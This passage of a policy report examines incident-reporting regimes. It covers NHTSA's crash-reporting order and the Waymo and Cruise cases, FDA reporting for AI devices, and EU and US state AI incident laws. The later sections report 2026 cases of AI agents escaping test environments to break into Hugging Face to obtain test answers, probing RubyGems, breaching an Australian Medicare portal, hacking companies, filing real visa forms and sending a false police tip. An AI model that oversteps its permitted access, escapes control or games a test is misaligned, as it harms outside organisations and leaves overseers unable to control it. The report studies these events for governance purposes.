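| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or it struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |
| A near miss or traffic violation without any impact | No report | No report |

The $1,000 damage threshold is one of three triggers for a monthly report. Another is a crash that involves no other vehicle, so a company must report a robotaxi that scrapes a post and does $200 of damage. The company does not have to report a crash in which another car bumps its stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage.

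NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can count as involved without touching anything. When a robotaxi brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide, the company must treat the robotaxi as involved if anyone alleges that it contributed.

The five days start when the company has "notice", meaning information from any source in any form, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company cannot wait to verify the facts. This closes the gap in the drug-trial rule, where the deadline usually runs from the company's own decision that an event qualifies. The notice rule does not help when a car sends no data and its owner does not complain. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one without, simply because it learns of more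 of them.

The current version of NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report the worst crashes within a day, report every crash involving an automated vehicle, however minor, and file a monthly report even when they had nothing to include. NHTSA now expects about 9,600 reports a year, each taking roughly two hours to prepare. In August 2025, the agency opened an audit of Tesla, some of whose reports had arrived months after the crash (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

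### Near misses and mileage

When NHTSA sought to renew the order in 2026, it rejected proposals to add near misses, fleet mileage and independent checks of each report. It said that near-miss reports would burden companies, and that it had deliberately narrowed the order to the kinds of report that had most helped its investigations. Independent checks would delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh.

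When discussing mileage, NHTSA called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

The objection about near misses is reasonable, since a large fleet may brake hard many times a day and somebody would have to decide which events count. The objection about mileage is weaker. NHTSA estimates that 67 companies will report crashes of automated vehicles. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage figure, that would add 1,608 hours a year, or about 8%, to the 19,208 hours that the order already requires. In return, researchers could calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

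A regulator could also collect reports of some events that involve no collision, if it chose events that leave a record. Since July 2026 California has let police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). An inspector can compare the notices the company passed on with the police's records, but could not check a company's own judgement of what was nearly a crash in this way.

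NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so critics will probably be able to argue for both changes again.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for such buses and then drove on.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a software update caused an existing feature to malfunction. The feature was meant to stop Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The feature had not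 caused this behaviour before the update, so a test of it alone could easily have missed the fault.

On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Nobody was hit, so the order did not require a report, and NHTSA learned of the problem from press coverage. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation on 17 October, lists one media report and none from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

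A few months later, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the order worked as intended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) cites a report made under the order as the reason for the agency's investigation.

By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

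Waymo kept its cars on the road. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a critique by the self-driving safety researcher Koopman, quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Waymo told a local television station that its cars had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. That comparison covers all kinds of driving, so it cannot show how the cars behave at a stopped school bus.

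Texas law does set a limit, since no driver may pass a stopped school bus, but the penalty was written for individual drivers. If each citation cost $300, as tickets in Austin did, the 12 that Waymo knew of would total $3,600. No rule required Waymo to suspend a version of its software after a set number of violations, and the district had no power to order a suspension.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause of the fault in October, and the company installed new software on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to issue a recall, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

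Although the recall changed nothing on the road, the filing gave the public an account of the cause and a date after which the fault should have disappeared, so NHTSA could compare later incidents with both.

### Whether the fix worked

Austin's school district kept recording violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the district's lawyer saying that five of the 19 came after Waymo reassured the district about its updates on 5 November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the new software. In December Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven buses that the district supplied. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after that, and by 20 January the district's count had reached 24.

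At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update had changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying still, and it could not correct a wrong answer from a person.

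On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That is weak evidence that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came almost 51 weeks later. If cars had passed buses at a constant rate throughout, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If there had instead been 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after, 60% would still have come afterwards, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. School holidays and the growth of the fleet would change the figures again.

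NHTSA needs the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered in each period. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for this figure for every vehicle, along with video of incidents that the crash-reporting order did not cover (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). A company that doesn't answer such a request can be fined up to $27,874 a day. Outsiders cannot do the calculation because NHTSA's public filing withholds the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

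A short test could not have settled the question either. If the two cars in Austin had each met a stopped bus every two minutes for four hours, they would have met 240 between them. Cars that still passed 1 stopped bus in 500 would have had a 62% chance of passing none of them.

The same difficulty may have arisen on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, concerns cars that drove at speed through construction zones. Waymo had begun updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. In November California's DMV barred its robotaxis from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV said that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

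Days later Waymo announced two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 vehicles were affected. Waymo had not finished a remedy for the closed-lane fault, and it is unclear whether this was the same fault it had tried to fix in June.

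News stories, a school district's cameras and crash reports led to recalls even though the driving policy had no numerical limit. Checking whether a remedy had worked proved at least as hard as finding the fault. The DMV could act without a numerical limit because it issues the permits, much as the FDA can halt a drug trial on a judgement about risk. NHTSA does not license driverless cars before they go on the road, so it usually has to show that a defect exists before it can force a recall.

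### Cruise and Avride

Waymo and Avride, which carries Uber passengers in Dallas, have both recalled driving software after federal investigations. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, but by then it was in worse trouble over what it had told regulators.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. In video calls on 3 October, Cruise staff played footage of the crash to officials over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those calls.

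| Authority | Action against Cruise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California's DMV | Suspended its permits for driverless cars | October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision | September 2024 |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine, with an admission that it had filed a false report | November 2024 |

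Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. As at Davis-Besse, losing permission to operate did far more damage than the fines.

The Cruise case is also relevant to NHTSA's decision not to require independent checks. The agency says it compares companies' reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints. Those sources could show that a crash happened, but the best record of the next few seconds was on Cruise's own cameras. A regulator could require companies to send the raw video whenever they report a serious injury, and allow a few extra days for the video so that the first report isn't delayed.

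### Why a missed diagnosis seldom leads to a report

The FDA's device-reporting rule works well for a pump with a cracked case, because the nurse can see the crack. An AI tool's error can be harder to notice. If a hospital's stroke tool marks a scan as clear, the doctor agrees, and the patient loses the ability to speak, the stroke is the obvious cause of the injury. The manufacturer learns of the tool's part in it only if someone looks at the scan again, finds the stroke, checks the tool's original result and reports the error.

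Few missed strokes are likely to be reported. If someone rereads the scan in 30% of cases, checks the tool's result in half of those, and reports one in ten of the errors they find, 100 missed strokes will produce one or two reports.

The manufacturer may also argue that an occasional miss is within specification. Hospitals must report serious injuries from devices, but doctors in their own offices do not have to.

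### What the FDA's device reports show

Researchers have searched the FDA's public database of device reports for AI products and found little about wrong answers. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) read 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with input data, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events. Patients were harmed in 16%. The way people used the device caused 7% of the events, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm.

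These proportions describe only the failures that people notice, such as when software rejects a blurred scan and shows the technician an error message. If the software misreads a clear scan, nothing alerts anyone to the mistake.

Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 adverse-event reports and found that AI was possibly involved in 108, while 148 did not contain enough information to tell. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) searched for reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found 943. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and most devices had none. A device with no reports may be safe, but it may also have few users or make mistakes that nobody traces back to it. Babic and colleagues add that the reporting form has no good way to record some failures typical of learned systems, such as a gradual loss of accuracy as the patient population changes.

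Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices and found that 60 of them had been recalled, 182 times in all. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, a kind of failure that seldom appears in adverse-event reports. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale had missed these faults.

A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. In February 2026 Reuters described TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries in the system's first three years or so on the market, before the AI was added, and it received at least 100 afterwards. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Without knowing how many operations used each version, nobody can say whether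 the risk rose.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA launched a single reporting system in March. It should make it easier to search for a product, but software versions and original scans will still be missing if nobody recorded them.

Another change reduced the number of products that the device rules cover. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that the doctor can review the basis for the advice. The FDA had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. In January 2026 it said it would stop enforcing the device rules against such software where only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. In practice, the companies that sell this software therefore do not have to report harm. Tools that analyse scans, like the stroke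 tool, remain devices.

Since new quality rules took effect on 2 February 2026, FDA inspectors can also ask for a manufacturer's internal audit reports, which the old rules did not let them demand. These reports could show whether the company's own staff had warned that a device's accuracy was falling, though some companies may respond by writing less candid audits.

### Approving updates in advance

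A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's agreement before it makes a significant change to a device. A manufacturer that wants to retrain its software every few months could therefore have to submit a new application each time. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without applying again.

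The FDA expects a plan to have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing and testing them, with the results that each update must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

For example, a plan for the stroke tool might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, but not offer it for children. The protocol might require the manufacturer to show, with 95% confidence, that each new version misses fewer than 5% of strokes. In a test on 1,400 stored scans of strokes, a version could miss at most 56. A version with a true miss rate of 4% would pass only about half the time, so the manufacturer would want a larger test. If a version failed, the manufacturer would have to keep the old one or apply to the FDA in the usual way.

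The bound has to stay fixed. If the plan instead allowed each version to be up to half a percentage point worse than the one before, ten compliant updates could raise the miss rate from 4% to 9%.

These plans come closer to an enforceable limit on a learned policy than anything in the crash-reporting order. They set a numerical bound, and the manufacturer may not release an update that fails to meet it. The 2022 law also lets the FDA require a manufacturer to notify it if a device does not work as intended under the plan. But the manufacturer usually runs the tests itself, and the FDA may not see the results until an inspection. An update can also pass tests on stored scans and then do worse in a hospital with different patients. A plan should therefore require the manufacturer to check accuracy after each release and restore the previous version if the miss rate exceeds the bound.

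NHTSA could ask for something similar when a company recalls its driving software. Waymo's school-bus filing described the new software but gave no result that would show the software had worked. Waymo could have stated how often the updated cars would pass a stopped bus, how many encounters it would count before reporting back, and how many violations would lead it to keep the cars away from buses until it found the cause.

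## Incident laws for general-purpose AI and the events of 2026

NHTSA and the FDA built their AI reporting on rules for older products, but general-purpose AI had no such rules. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers to report some incidents. In 2026, several AI agents escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Those events show which kinds of incident the laws cover and where they have gaps.

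### Triggers, deadlines and penalties

The EU's AI Act has two reporting requirements. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reports under Article 55.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
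| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | Set by each member state |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an authority able to respond | $1 million per violation |
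| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Illinois and New York laws use essentially California's definition of an incident.

Only Article 55 and the California law were in force in early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the beginning of 2027. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 73 applies only to systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so in practice it will not take effect until they do.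 Even then, it will add little for the insulin controller, because European device law already makes manufacturers report injuries and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for medical devices.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73. The consultation ran until 7 November 2025, and the guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

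The laws define their triggers mainly by harm that has already happened. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an incident is "serious" under the AI Act if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

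California's "critical safety incident" is narrower:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

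SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth item doesn't require harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

The law firm O'Melveny notes that California's Attorney General enforces the penalty against large developers. The $1 million penalty is small for such companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, and the EU could fine it $600 million. If the state had a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the penalty would deter only companies that stood to gain less than $100,000 by not reporting it.

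### Agents in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems. Some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that they were in effect trying to steal the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to KQED. OpenAI then disclosed the event publicly and notified the AI Office. It also published a technical report and allowed the evaluator METR to investigate.

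OpenAI had no duty to report the event to California. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The text of the law supports that conclusion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was killed or injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest, but it applies only if the model deceived OpenAI, and breaking into another company does not meet that condition.

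The law therefore worked as written but missed one of the year's best-known AI failures. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, as Constantin reported in August (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), but the order does not change the threshold while agencies write them.

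### Was it a "serious incident" in Europe?

On a narrow reading of the AI Act, OpenAI did not have to tell the AI Office either. Fischer and Presta observe that the attack arguably caused none of the four listed harms. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and it is hard to identify a breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property.

On a wider reading, the event was reportable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) takes this view, though it warns that the Act may not cover future incidents. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The code of practice gives its signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The Act's own list could also be read to cover the event, since "property"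 could include a company's servers, and a breach that exposed personal data might infringe data-protection law.

The wider reading is the better guide for a company that has signed the code, but it is a weaker basis for a fine, because a court would have to interpret the Act, whose definition does not mention cyberattacks. OpenAI's decision to report the event does not settle the question, since a cautious company may report when it is unsure.

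It is also unclear whether the Act covers testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside another company's servers is certainly in the real world, but its developer did not mean to test it there, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption applies.

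OpenAI seems to have applied the reporting duty narrowly in other cases. In September, independent researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The company also had not reported its agents' use of a German-language website as an improvised message board.

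### Late notice to Australia

OpenAI also discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month before telling the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before completing its internal investigation.

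None of the laws above clearly required it to do even that much. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition, and that no US federal law clearly requires a report. It is unclear whether the EU's duty covers a breach in Australia. Where these laws do apply, the report mostly goes to the developer's regulator. They give the organisation that the agent broke into no general right to be told, although that organisation needs to check its systems. A duty to warn the victim would have been more useful to Australia than a report to Californian or EU regulators.

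In a similar case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

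No law in force clearly required that report. The forms injured nobody and did no serious damage, so they fell outside the Californian and European definitions. They were still a useful warning, because a model that submits a real form when it should be practising might also submit a payment or a prescription.

Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

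A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because Anthropic took far longer to notice the police tip than to report it. A requirement to search agents' logs every week for contact with outside systems would help more in such cases. In Australia, OpenAI already knew about the breach, so a 72-hour deadline that covered it would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks.

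### What the AI Office has asked

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Reports differ on when it sent its first requests for information, mainly because it sent more than one round. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In them, the Office asked developers of advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

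In early October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient. A Commission spokesperson, cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, said the questions concern how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

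In early December a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies. Reports that the EU "is investigating" both companies, such as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), are therefore true only in a loose sense. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, without having to settle whether OpenAI had to report them.

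A request for information has legal force even though it opens no investigation. A company that ignores one can receive a second, stricter request and then a fine for failing to answer. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) adds that the AI Office can require the developer to reduce a risk.

### The White House's demand

In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. The next day, as Hoefer recounts, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

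No statute backed the word "must", and the agencies' practices are explicitly voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had also signed a White House accord that committed them to four layers of controls and audits. Fischer and Presta class the accord as self-governance. A company that stayed silent in November 2026 would have displeased the White House but probably would not have broken any federal reporting law.

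Federal requests can still have some legal effect. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so a company that chooses to report must report truthfully. California could also give the federal practices more force. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then comply with California's law by following the federal standard.

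The practices contain a better trigger than any of the laws. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The practices define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The Hugging Face attack was a control incident by these definitions, and the visa forms case probably was too.

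### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September, GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, proposed seven changes to the US state and EU rules. The table pairs each proposal with a 2026 event it might have changed.

| Recommendation in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* | Event it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Anthropic's model filed visa forms that did no apparent harm |
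| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was voluntary and limited |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face stopped the agents before OpenAI knew they were its own |
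| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI could not confirm what its agents had tried to do at RubyGems |
| Pilot legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI finished its own investigation before telling Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Models from three developers got into outside systems |

Covering internal testing would probably make the biggest difference, since most of these incidents happened during tests, where the EU's research exemption leaves the most doubt. Data preservation may be the easiest requirement to enforce, since an inspector can ask for last month's logs and see whether they exist.

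Near misses are harder to define. Wei and Heim count them all as incidents, which is sensible for research. A legal duty that broad would leave developers unsure what to report, because almost any error by a capable agent could have caused harm in some circumstances.

### The case against wider duties

Critics of wider reporting can point to the number of alerts. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people have to check what automated monitors flag, and that this burden grows as the systems grow. If a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and its monitors flag 0.1% of them, there will be 10,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, the developer would need about 200 full-time workers just to decide which ones to report. If it reported even 1% of them, the regulator would get 100 reports a day from that company alone.

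This is a good argument against reporting every alert, but a narrower trigger would avoid most of the problem. Developers could report within 72 hours whenever an agent enters, or tries to enter, an outside system without permission, and send monthly totals for attempts that their controls blocked. The outside organisation often has its own record of the contact, so a regulator could sometimes check whether a developer had left something out.

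Reports can also reveal weaknesses, since a full account of how an agent escaped might help someone else repeat it. California therefore exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The state will share them with legislators and the governor, but may first remove what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will also produce a yearly report on the incidents. This approach protects secrets, but a yearly summary is a slow way to warn other developers about a fault their own agents may share. Publishing reports with the names removed works in aviation because there are so many pilots, but with only a handful of leading AI developers, readers could often guess which one had filed a report.

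The most difficult objection is that reporting duties can expose companies to penalties for being honest. Hoefer notes that a candid report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The events of 2026 lend the objection some support. OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face and may now face a formal investigation, whereas it had said nothing about RubyGems until outsiders found the evidence.

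Companies may face less legal exposure than they fear under American criminal law, though not necessarily from civil claims. Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

Full immunity would excuse faults that a developer already knew about. The law could instead specify, as the drug rules do, that a report is not an admission of causing harm. The regulator could also make the penalty for concealing an incident much larger than the penalty for the incident itself, though California's $1 million maximum leaves little room for that difference.

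### How the laws fare against the five conditions

These laws mostly impose duties to report, and none of them limits how often a model may cause harm. Their numbers either set reporting deadlines, such as 72 hours, or define a catastrophe that must be reported, using figures such as 50 casualties and $1 billion. Like the developers' capability thresholds, these numbers do not set an acceptable failure rate. The laws therefore fail the first two conditions for a safety limit, which are a measured quantity tied to harm and a number that someone can justify.

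A reporting deadline works better as a standalone rule. It is easy to measure, and defending three days over thirty doesn't require a theory of AI risk. But the regulator can enforce a deadline only if it learns that the incident happened. Hugging Face noticed the agents before OpenAI traced them, and outside researchers exposed the RubyGems case, so detection in 2026 depended heavily on people who had no duty to look. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, which should bring in more reports from such sources. Auditors with access to logs would also help.

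Crossing a limit also has to trigger an effective response. SB 53 requires a report after a critical safety incident but does not make the developer stop the model or the test. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, much as the FDA can impose a clinical hold, but must first reach a judgement. Under the voluntary federal practices, which are closer to the rule for reactors, developers should preserve the evidence, find the root cause and strengthen controls before the system resumes operation. However, the developer decides when that work is done, whereas a reactor operator needs the NRC's permission.

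The EU comes closest to meeting the last condition, an outside check with a penalty. Its AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and a fine of 3% of turnover would matter to any developer. By early December 2026, the Office had not fined anyone for failing to report an incident under Article 55, and the dispute over what "serious" means will make the first case harder.

The federal definition of a control incident could eventually give regulators a measurable rate to limit, which they now lack. If a developer ran 10 million test tasks in a month and found 20 control incidents, its rate would be 2 per million. A regulator could set a maximum rate and require testing to pause above it. Developers would first have to count tasks and incidents in the same way. The regulator would also have to check the logs itself, because a developer with poor monitoring would miss incidents and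 report a lower rate.
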